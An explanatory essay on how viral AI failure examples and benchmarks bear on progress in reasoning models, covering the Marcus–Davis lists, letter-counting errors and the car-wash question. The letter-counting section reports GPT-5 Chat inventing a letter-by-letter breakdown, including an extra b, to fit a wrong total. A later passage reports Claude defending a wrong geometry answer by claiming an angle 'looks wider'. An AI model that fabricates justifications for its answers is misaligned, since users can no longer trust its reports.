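# Failure Examples and the Pace of Progress in AI Reasoning Models

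## What a failure example can and cannot show

A failure example is a task that an AI model gets wrong and that someone cites as evidence about what AI can or cannot do. It is typically a task a child could manage, such as a short sum or a question about everyday objects, and it starts to circulate soon after a company releases a new model. Critics treat it as a sign that progress is slower or shallower than the company's test scores suggest. Defenders reply that the next model will get it right, and it often does. People have had this argument over successive releases since at least 2020.

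### Reasoning models and how people test them

Language models produce text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often several letters long, that the model reads and writes as one unit. Developers train these models first on very large amounts of text, then on narrower material for particular uses. Earlier chatbots mostly went straight from the question to the answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the ones that earned a reward.

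The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, includes a riddle and two answers adapted from real model responses. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then defended that answer line by line. A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and chose the coffee bean.

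*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reasoning model. The model wrote 16 attempts at each training question, and a program checked only the final answers and the format. Each attempt's weight was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 are right and the format is the same throughout, a right attempt weighs about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the model more likely to write text like the right attempts. DeepSeek gave no instruction in how to reason. Even so, the average accuracy of an experimental version called R1-Zero on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew steadily longer.

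What a finished model can do also depends on its reasoning effort and its harness. Reasoning effort is the setting for how much computation the model spends on intermediate steps. The harness, also called scaffolding, is the software around the model that controls what it sees, remembers and can do, such as run code or search the web. Either can change how models compare. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a November 2026 commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led one independent ranking at its maximum effort but was level with its rivals at a slightly lower one.

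Most claims about progress rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark eventually saturates, meaning that the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. This happened to MMLU, a collection of exam questions that developers once quoted at every release. Leading models passed 90% on it, as the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI noted in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which argues for a harder replacement.

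*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a benchmark can distinguish the best model from the fifth-best. It divides the gap between their scores by the gap's standard error to get R, then computes an index, exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the gap is within the noise. To keep very large tests from dominating, the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 400 questions counts as 20. On such a test, scores of 95% and 93% give an index of about 0.93, and scores of 95% and 80% give about 0.11. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above.

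Akhtar and colleagues also describe a different condition, stagnation, in which the top models have similar scores well below the ceiling. The two conditions are hard to tell apart in practice, and the index alone does not distinguish them. The difference matters a lot for judging progress, because scores on a stagnant benchmark can start to rise again when a new method arrives. They mention reasoning models as one such method.

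### Three quantities in one argument

One side of the dispute holds that developers soon fix whatever failures people cite, and the other that people always find new ones. Some critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, add that the examples are symptoms of gaps that no single fix removes. Old failures can disappear while new ones turn up every month, so neither observation refutes the other.

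Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish how fast developers fix cited failures, how hard it is to find new ones, and how fast overall capability rises. These can change independently. A company can fix a model's failure on a famous riddle in a week through targeted training on similar riddles, and the model may be no better at anything else. A model can also improve enormously at long programming jobs while its rate of silly mistakes barely changes.

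The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy thinks something like the latter explains why the two camps talk past each other. In The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions*, he contrasts people who judge AI by a free chatbot's mistakes with people who use the best models, in capable harnesses, for professional work. Both groups were right about what they had seen, because in the same months in 2026 OpenAI's free voice mode got simple questions wrong while its paid coding product could spend an hour restructuring a large program.

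### How many failures should critics expect?

Suppose critics try 1,000 simple questions on each of three successive models, whose failure rates on such questions are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If p is the failure rate and n the number of questions, the critics should expect np failures, and their chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Expected failures in 1,000 questions | Chance of at least one | Questions needed for a 95% chance of one |
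|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | practically 100% | about 30 |
| 1% | 10 | over 99.9% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 63% | about 3,000 |

The newest model is a hundred times more reliable than the oldest, but it will still, more likely than not, produce a failure that someone can screenshot. Over 10,000 questions, the chance of at least one failure is above 99.9%. The existence of a failure is therefore compatible with fast progress, slow progress or none. The last column is more informative because the effort needed to find a failure grows in proportion to the improvement.

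The number of tries also changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the number of people using such systems at almost a billion. If the number of users grows tenfold while the failure rate falls tenfold, the number of failure examples stays the same, and a reader who judges by that number will see no progress.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies the same arithmetic to dangerous outputs. It points out that tests before release contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day, so a behaviour absent from the tests can still appear after release. In its version, each query has its own probability of producing the bad output, and much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

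That refinement exposes the weak point of the worked example, which assumes that critics pick questions at random. An experienced critic tries the kinds of question that earlier models got wrong, and finds failures much faster than the average rate would suggest. One weakness can also yield hundreds of examples, since a model that miscounts letters will do so in many words. A reader can't learn anything about the failure rate from a screenshot without also knowing how many questions the critic tried, how the critic chose them, and whether the failure recurs when someone rewords the question.

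A single failure does settle some claims. One confirmed error refutes the claim that a model never errs on simple questions, and where one error can do serious harm, its existence matters whatever the trend. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, treats trick questions roughly this way, as a check on claims of infallibility. Its author had the impression that such questions were getting harder to find. The newsletter cites SimpleBench, a test built from them, on which models had climbed close to the average human score in a year and a half. Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly missed the author's favourite school arithmetic problem.

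A more systematic measure has been available since November 2026, when Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* introduced a benchmark of 544 elementary prompts, in text and images, across 20 basic abilities. The exam repeats each question with slight variations and gives credit only if the model is right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, answering every question correctly in 92.4% of the groups. When one correct answer per group was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%.

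Nearly all of these models' remaining failures on the exam are on questions that the same model gets right on other attempts. Small error rates would produce about the same gap between the two scores. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only about a 90% chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row. Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, which amounts to an organised search for failure examples.

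### The opposite selection effect

Benchmarks are also selective, mostly in ways that favor the models. According to Epoch AI, reasoning benchmarks usually consist of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that an expert can finish in a few hours. They don't measure work that lacks these features. In one test, Epoch AI's staff laid out the labelled parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked in which step of the manual each part first appears. Top models scored around 40%. In light testing, people finished the task in well under half an hour.

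The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models also works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and these are the easiest tasks to turn into a benchmark. According to The Decoder, Karpathy expects the largest gains in code and mathematics for this reason, and smaller ones in writing or consulting. A chart made up of checkable tasks will therefore overstate how fast models are improving at other tasks.

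Developers choose which scores to publish. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the graphs at the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra as "somewhat selected" to show the model at its best. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2026) summarises a study of 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have used. At least one company's models had scored above 80% on 27 of them, and 60% of the other 25 dated from 2025. The study found that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, later releases tend to use it less or drop it. This hides both easy successes and old failures, and it interrupts the long series of scores that would show a trend.

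Like the critics, some test makers select questions that models get wrong. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, received over 70,000 submissions, of which about 13,000 stumped the models they tried, and kept 2,500. Questions had to stump those models to be included, so first scores were bound to be low. Such a filter also lets through questions that a model missed only by bad luck, so some of the later rise in scores would have happened without any improvement in the models.

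The argument that benchmarks overstate ability rests on more than selection. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) argues that test questions leak into training data and that developers tune their models to the tests, so a score becomes a poor measure of ability once developers target it. Psychologists know that coaching for IQ tests likewise raises scores and makes them worse predictors of anything else. Fodor adds that few benchmark makers have shown that high scores correlate with success at real work, and that many answer keys contain errors. In Fodor's most striking example, GPT-4's accuracy on a set of physics questions fell from 65% on the published version to 26% on newly generated ones.

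Much of this evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models, and the point about leaks has since lost some force. Epoch AI now runs a benchmark of unsolved mathematical problems, which have no known answers to leak. The doubt about whether test results carry over to real work has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions. This gap also affects measures of the overall trend, such as the chart of task length by the evaluation group METR.

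### Three readings of a failure

When a model gets something wrong, it may lack the ability, it may have the ability but not show it under the test's conditions, or the test may be flawed.

Critics usually assume that a model fails because it lacks an ability. According to *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), that inference holds only if no equally good explanation is compatible with the model having the ability. Cognitive scientists have long separated competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A student may fail an exam on familiar material because of nerves, or pass by cheating without knowing the material. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely to discount successes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies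 it both ways, so neither one pass nor one failure is enough to show whether a model has a capacity.

A model can fail a task even when it has the relevant ability. Most plainly, the same model can fail a problem when limited to a few intermediate steps and solve it when allowed more. The form of the input can also hide an ability, because a model that receives words in chunks does not directly receive their letters. Comparisons with people can mislead if the two are tested under different conditions. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a case in which people had beaten language models at grammar in deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When given a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as the people or better.

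What counts as a mere condition is not always obvious. In one kind of puzzle, the solver sees ABC change to ABE and must make the same change to another string of letters. Models did well with the normal alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run code. Millière and Rathkopf think this could explain the gap. A critic may fairly answer that an ability that fails whenever a puzzle requires counting is narrower than the term "reasoning by analogy" suggests.

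Faulty tests are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or ambiguous questions, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks they studied. OpenAI found that in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, many of the tasks that models often failed had checks that rejected working solutions. A plateau in scores on that benchmark would have partly reflected faulty grading. A single failure example is similarly misleading when the question has two defensible answers, or when most people would also get it wrong but nobody has tested them.

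To judge whether a failure comes from a missing ability or from the test conditions, a tester can check the answer key, give people the same question under the same conditions, and then vary the wording, effort, tools, and number of tries one at a time. A failure that persists through all these checks is good evidence of a missing ability. If the failure disappears when the effort is increased, that suggests the conditions caused it, provided the new prompt didn't give away the answer. Defenders who blame the conditions need to run that check, because they could always excuse a failure by citing a condition that no one has tested.

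## The lists of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, 2020 to 2023

Marcus set the pattern in January 2020 with *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient. It listed errors by GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 continued whatever text a user typed, so Marcus wrote openings that a person could finish with a little arithmetic or everyday knowledge. After "I put two trophies on a table, and then add another", GPT-2 gave a total of five trophies. For four plates with one cookie on each, it gave a total of 24 cookies. It correctly predicted that someone who grew up in Athens would speak Greek, but wrote that someone from the Greek island of Mykonos spoke "fluent Creole".

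Marcus used these errors as evidence in an old dispute about the mind. Nativists, including Marcus, hold that intelligence starts from innate structure, such as built-in ways of representing objects, space and causes. Empiricists hold that experience is nearly enough. GPT-2 had almost no built-in knowledge and had learned from 40 gigabytes of text, so Marcus treated it as a fair trial of the empiricist view and concluded that the view had so far failed. He argued that predicting the next word is different from working out what has happened in a story. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) proposed building AI around cognitive models instead, meaning internal representations of the world that a system can consult and reason about.

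### The GPT-3 list

OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion. In August, Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, responded in *MIT Technology Review* with *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). They sorted GPT-3's errors under six headings: biological, physical, social and psychological reasoning; the tracking of objects and individuals; and non sequiturs.

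In the biological example, someone with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." For a prompt about getting a dining table through a narrow doorway, its output was to saw the door in half and remove the top. Another prompt described clothes left at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, and GPT-3 produced "I have a lot of clothes."

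Marcus and Davis expected defenders to say that GPT-3 had the relevant knowledge but had misunderstood the question. They had found that GPT-3 called the juice mixture safe when a longer prompt offered "dangerous" and "safe" as options. They answered that users can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good argument that GPT-3 was unreliable, but it gives less support to their stronger claim, that GPT-3 did not even infer that grape juice is a drink. Wording also mattered for the older list. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes a test that presented Marcus's GPT-2 questions as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and GPT-3 handled every question tried.

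OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so a colleague ran the prompts for them, most of them at two settings: one where GPT-3 always produced its most probable continuation, and one that allowed some randomness. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 results: 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Marcus and Davis called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried the prompts on a game powered by GPT-3 and discarded those it handled well.

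Some of the famous failures also depended on the randomness setting. With randomness allowed, GPT-3's answer was to take the dining table apart, which Marcus and Davis marked as a success. Their non sequitur example, in which a person stirs lemonade with a cigarette and the text ends with the founding of a cremation association, also had a successful answer at the other setting. The grape juice answer was wrong at both settings, so it is the better example of a failure.

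### The exchange of 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander discussed both lists in June 2022 in his Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet*, after a disagreement with a reader about image generators. He described a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI, and somebody, usually Marcus, finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. Within a few years a bigger model of the same kind passes them, the objectors find slightly less trivial tasks, and the cycle starts again.

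Alexander gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it passed between five and seven, depending on how strict the marking is. He also tried a similar question for each, in case OpenAI had trained the model on the published wording, and concluded that it had not. He gave the newer version 4.5 points on six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. He attributed the improvement to size, but OpenAI had also trained the newer version to follow instructions, so the test couldn't separate the two causes.

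Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the questions. GPT-3 still gave Spanish as the fluent language of a person who grew up in Trenton, New Jersey. He pointed out that Americans rarely tell each other that they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess for how such a text continues. When he changed the text to be about the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 gave English.

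Alexander did not think this refuted Marcus. If a user typed "hello" in the middle of a long conversation, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA would return the greeting as if the conversation had just begun. A programmer could fix that without giving ELIZA anything like human intelligence. Alexander thought that Marcus might be right about a missing ingredient, but that none of the examples had identified it.

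In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus conceded that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly. But he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, their lack of cognitive models of the world, had changed. In his view, they had seen more text and could imitate it better. He offered to bet that he and Davis would find many failures within a day if given unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander turned the bet down in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to succeed, so the bet could not have distinguished their views.

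Davis raised a more technical objection, that Alexander had retested only prompts the old version got wrong, so he could detect improvement but not deterioration. Luck can also look like improvement in such a retest, as it can in later scores on Humanity's Last Exam. If GPT-3 got each prompt right 45% of the time at random, it would pass two or three of six old failures on a second try without having improved. Real prompts differ in difficulty, so the true effect of luck would be smaller.

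Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 prompts from the 2020 collection on a newer version of GPT-3, including some that the older version had passed. The success rate was 50%, up from 45%, but the newer version failed some prompts that the older one had passed. One prompt described six frogs on a log, then had two leave and three join. GPT-3 correctly gave the total as seven in 2020, but gave five in 2022.

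This is the best evidence Marcus had in the exchange, though it is weaker than it looks. Assuming the tests are independent, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 18. The marking was also strict. One answer sensibly suggested asking a waiter for a spoon, but failed because it added that one could ask for a fork if there were no spoons. Davis and Marcus themselves noticed that bizarre answers had become much rarer, which a count of failures does not measure.

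### GPT-4 and the old questions

In 2023 one of Alexander's readers gave GPT-4 the 15 prompts from his post and told it to complete each in 50 words or less. GPT-4 got all 15 right. The reader did not try the rest of Marcus's published prompts, and again tested only old failures.

By then the questions had been online for years, and people who discussed the result suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on them. Marcus had warned against testing models with well-known examples word for word. But the web pages mostly reproduced GPT-3's wrong continuations, and it isn't obvious how training on those would teach a model the right ones. The reader also reworded some of the prompts, though only a couple, and GPT-4 did just as well. A perfect score after 4.5 out of 6 is hard to attribute to luck, and the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 was better at short questions of this type.

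### What would count as closing the gap?

Marcus's reply to Alexander is coherent, but it needs some observation that would count against it. He named one that same month in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, promising to post a video admitting he was wrong if a future GPT-10, the same as GPT-3 but bigger, could watch whole films and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. He also objected that he had never claimed proof, only evidence that researchers should consider alternatives. He put the chance that AI needs a paradigm shift at 90%, compared with Alexander's 60%, and the chance that it needs explicit manipulation of symbols at 80%, compared with Alexander's 34%.

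Marcus's condition applies only to a model that is bigger and otherwise unchanged. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on reasoning, and harnesses that let models write and run programs. If such a system passes Marcus's test, he can credit these additions. Alexander can reply that the system still descends from GPT-3. He had given a 90% chance that the same would be true of the first system most people accept as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the flexibility of a human mind.

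In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that each new GPT would avoid its predecessor's blunders, and said that even if it did, this would not show that GPTs were approaching general intelligence. This is a fair warning against overconfidence. But if a failure is evidence against a general ability, a success must be at least slight evidence for it.

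Suppose a reader thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a general grasp of everyday physics. A model with that grasp would pass a fresh question 95% of the time, and a model without it 50%. A failure lowers the reader's probability that the model has the grasp from 50% to about 9%, while a pass raises it to about 66%. If the developer has trained the model on that question, both kinds of model pass equally often and the result is uninformative, so a useful retest needs fresh questions.

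In mid-2022 critics could easily find new failures. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (Davis, 2022) lists failures that Davis collected over about two weeks. They made up most of what he tried, excluding one type of question that he expected GPT-3 to answer well. On his first attempt to break a popular prompting trick, he told GPT-3 that a cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months. On Google's 2026 exam, by contrast, the best model seldom missed an elementary question. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Davis was trying to make the model fail and Google used a fixed set of questions. But the gap is so wide that it has almost certainly become much harder to make models fail on short everyday questions. Marcus had written in 2022 that GPT-4 might make fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that breaking it might take three paragraphs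 instead of one.

A commenter on the GPT-4 retest proposed a better test of Marcus's position. If some class of problems will remain hard for language models, someone should be able to build a benchmark from it on which models keep struggling. The builder would define the class in advance, such as physical reasoning in two sentences, and write new questions for every generation of models. If Marcus is right, scores should stay well below those of people. The 2020 list can't serve as this benchmark because Marcus and Davis had filtered it against one particular model and told researchers not to use it as a benchmark. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the proposal because it uses natural variations of simple problems.

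Another commenter thought the demand unfair because nobody has an exact definition of human flexibility, so critics have no fixed list of requirements to publish. The commenter argued that it is reasonable to say AGI has not arrived as long as people keep finding important abilities that models lack. That seems right, but it is a much weaker claim than Marcus's. An approach could close each gap in turn even as people find new ones, whereas Marcus holds that one particular gap will stay open.

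### A stale example and a friendly critic

In early 2025, Marcus's *ChatGPT in Shambles* described mistakes that a newer model already avoided. Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of US states, and it left out more states than it included. After he complained, it produced a longer list that omitted Alaska. He then asked it to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. He was using the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a May 2024 model that lacked the newer training in reasoning. A critic with a $20 subscription gave similar requests to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which listed all 50 states and counted the vowels in their names. The critic acknowledged that some of the figures in the table were probably wrong. Marcus had accurately shown what a free user would get, but his examples were poor evidence about the limits of AI because o1 had been out for months.

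*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Sotala, 2025) is harder to dismiss. Kaj Sotala used Anthropic's Claude regularly, including for writing fiction, and tested several reasoning models. One task was a sliding puzzle with six named tiles and three empty squares on a three-by-three grid. Claude 3.7, with extended thinking on, made illegal moves, and tiles vanished and reappeared in its solution. Four other models moved tiles diagonally. GPT-4.5 called its 30-move solution minimal, but 15 moves are enough. No solution can be shorter, because the tiles start 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 3 squares from their targets, a total of 15. Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm, then wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

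Other items on the list were closer to ordinary use. Models told to ask one question at a time asked several. The reasoning model o1 kept losing at tic-tac-toe to the same strategy. In one story, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, but later in the scene Claude had her touch the object in her pocket. GPT-3 had failed at this kind of object tracking within two sentences on the 2020 list, and Claude failed over the length of a scene, roughly as Marcus had predicted. Not every item was sound. Sotala thought it absurd that Claude had federal agents pose as health inspectors when they could use their own authority, but a commenter replied that real law enforcement agencies sometimes pose as others.

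Sotala went beyond listing things AI can't do, arguing that developers could easily train models to pass every item and that doing so would be no evidence of progress toward AGI. Sotala worried that models had not already gained these abilities from so much other training, and so would keep failing at whatever nobody had trained them for. The arithmetic above supports Sotala's claim about progress when passes come from targeted training, but the claim goes too far if a model passes because its general reasoning has improved.

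In the original post, Sotala was 70% confident that reasoning models would not change the overall picture. In the discussion that followed, Sotala considered how a model might learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier detail, and lowered the figure to 30% at most.

Models soon solved several of the listed problems. Commenters found that o1 and o3 solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, and o4-mini-high gave a valid 15-move solution on the day of its release. It is debatable whose theory this favors, since the language model chose the method but an explicit symbolic procedure did the search. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro described the same kind of search but did not run it, and wrongly answered 23 moves.

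Models took slightly longer to master tic-tac-toe. In August 2025, according to later comments on Sotala's post, GPT-5 still lost in the usual way, but its reasoning version blocked the first trap and won. According to another comment, Claude Opus 4 was checking whether a coach's messages stayed within a ten-sentence limit, and repeatedly reported that messages with fewer than ten sentences had exceeded it.

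## Viral questions: counting letters and the car wash

Marcus, Davis and Sotala published lists of failures, but the best-known examples since 2024 are single questions that anyone can type into a chatbot. In 2024 people asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and most chatbots answered two instead of three. In February 2026 they asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and most chatbots recommended walking. Both questions are short and have one expected answer, so researchers could ask dozens of models each question many times.

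### How tokens hide letters

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list. GPT-4o's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", as Fu, Ferrando and colleagues explain in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* (2024). The model receives three numbers, and the number for "berry" does not show that the token contains two r's. The model can only have learned that in training, for instance from text that spells words out. To say immediately how many r's the word contains, it has to retrieve the number in each token (zero, one and two) and add them up within the computation that produces a single token of output.

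Spelling the word out first makes this much easier. When a model writes the letters with spaces or hyphens between them, each letter normally becomes a separate token, and the model's earlier output becomes input for what it writes next. It can then put a running total beside each r, so each step involves recognising one letter and adding one. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) recommends asking a chatbot to list the letters and then count the r's in its list. GPT-4o answered correctly when prompted this way. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview worked through the word without that help and took about 22 seconds.

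Models miscounted letters in many words besides "strawberry." Fu and colleagues asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words. GPT-4o did best, with an error in 17% of the words, while most of the models failed on more than half. That test is stricter than the viral question because one miscounted letter makes the whole word count as a failure. Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked about one letter at a time. GPT-4o was right 89.45% of the time, and the average over seven models was 77.34%. Someone who tried a dozen words would probably have found a failure, even though the models usually got such questions right.

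In both studies, tokens play a smaller role than in the popular explanation. Fu and colleagues found that errors correlated weakly with the number of tokens in a word (0.14 to 0.30, depending on the model) and more strongly with the number of repeated letters (0.45 to 0.72). Repetition could explain the usual wrong answer. A model that detects an r in "raw" and an r in "berry", but misses the second r in "berry", will count two.

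Tokens matter more in some other tasks. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) compared English words with random strings of the same length. Tokenizers split the random strings into smaller pieces, of about 1.9 characters each compared with 3.2 for English. Models did better on the random strings in 23 of the 25 comparisons with a significant difference, even though English words are more familiar. When models counted the characters in a word without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for English words of one token to 46.2% for words of six or more, which are also longer. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%, though the models tested with and without reasoning were not all the same. But Qwen3.6-27B recognised palindromes less reliably with reasoning than without it.

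Models may also have more information about letters than their tokens suggest. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to read the letter count from a model's internal activity. In models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the early and middle layers contained information about the right count, but components in the last layers lowered its probability. These models had to answer in a single token, and they scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. They are tiny compared with frontier models, but they are a concrete example of models answering incorrectly despite having information about the right answer.

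### From "strawberry" to "blueberry"

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with high scores on questions from a Harvard-MIT mathematics tournament, as Sherwood News reported. On 7 August the sociologist Kieran Healy posted an exchange in which GPT-5 repeatedly counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. The post spread widely among people who already found the release disappointing.

It was unclear which model had answered Healy, because ChatGPT used a router that sent some questions to a reasoning model and others to a faster one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been broken at the time. Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2025), therefore put the question to ten models directly. He first asked about "strawberry" 100 times, and every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash was right every time. He then ran 274 trials with "blueberry". Most models still made no errors,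 including some that did not reason first, but GPT-5 Chat, the version without reasoning, was wrong very often, and the router could not have caused those errors because Woolf had bypassed it.

The order of the steps matters. In some of its answers, GPT-5 Chat gave the total of three first and then wrote a breakdown to match, in one case by adding an extra b to the word, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 spelled the word, checked each letter and then gave the total. Healy had also tried different formats, including some that put each letter in its own token, and still got three, so tokens can't be the whole explanation.

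Woolf suspected that developers had trained their models on "strawberry" because they knew people would ask. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) offers some support, reporting that in November 2025 the leading models answered the original question correctly but still failed on small variations. Gemini, for example, failed when the word had an extra r and a parenthesis after it. These were screenshots from a few attempts, so they are weak evidence of how common such errors were. Woolf's results with "blueberry" are better evidence. They suggest that most models had improved at counting letters in general, since the models had finished training before that word became famous. GPT-5 Chat was the exception, and its result fits Woolf's suspicion of targeted training.

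### Which model did the video test?

The comedian known as Husk has since made many of the most popular failure videos, mostly by talking to ChatGPT's voice mode. In one video, described in Landymore's *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*, he asks ChatGPT to time a mile run and stops the timer after a few seconds. ChatGPT tells him he took over ten minutes. Altman called this a "known issue" that would take a year to fix, according to Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026). Axios accepted that the failures were real but thought Husk's audience drew the "broadest possible conclusion" from them, that AI can't do anything useful.

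In July 2026 Husk asked OpenAI's new voice model, GPT-Live-1, how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, it answered two instead of four, and another user found that it also failed on "strawberry". On 13 September Husk posted a longer exchange about the same word, which The Poke published with viewers' reactions in *This hilarious video of ChatGPT's struggle to spell 'Seventeen'*. Several viewers quoted ChatGPT's running count: "E, that's three. E, that's still three." By that point ChatGPT was naming the letters one at a time, so the mistake was in the running total and hidden letters do not explain it.

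One viewer joked about agreeing with "gpt 6". If Husk was using voice mode, as he usually does, he was probably talking to a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) lists GPT-Live-1 as the default voice model for paying users and a mini version as the default for everyone else. These models listen and speak at the same time, which leaves little time for long reasoning before they answer. They can pass harder questions to a frontier model in the background. The developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that this was GPT-5.5 at the July launch. A question about the spelling of "seventeen" doesn't look hard, so the voice model may well have answered it alone, though viewers had no way to tell.

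Willison adds that before July, voice mode ran on a model from the era of GPT-4o, the 2024 model behind Marcus's table of states. The timer video therefore tested technology about two years behind OpenAI's best, an extreme case of the gap Karpathy described between everyday and frontier versions. A newer voice system does not necessarily close that gap. Nuance Labs introduced a talking avatar called Emma in November 2026 and acknowledges that Emma struggles to count letters in words, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Avatar 'Emma' Melts Down Into Screams and Laughter*.

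The same uncertainty affects text chats. In October 2026 the writer Alex Berenson described how his daughter had asked Claude to check a ninth-grade geometry problem. The figure showed three angles of 3x + 15, 4x − 5 and 5y degrees, which were equal because they were in matching positions. Claude correctly used the first two to find that x = 20, which makes each angle 75 degrees and y = 15. But it treated the third angle as the neighbouring angle of 105 degrees and got y = 21. When she objected, it kept its answer and claimed that the angle "looks wider". It changed its answer only after she made it look again at where the angle was.

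Claude's algebra was right for the figure it had described, so the mistake was in reading the image. The failure is therefore weak evidence about mathematical reasoning, and Berenson accepts that frontier models can solve very hard mathematics. He objects that consumer versions are still unreliable. One conversation can support that complaint, but it doesn't show how unreliable they are, and he names neither the model nor the reasoning setting. Testing whether the failure reflects a limit of AI would require giving the same image to Anthropic's strongest model several times at high effort.

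### The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin wrote that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether he should walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Jo (2026) reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* that the post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News.

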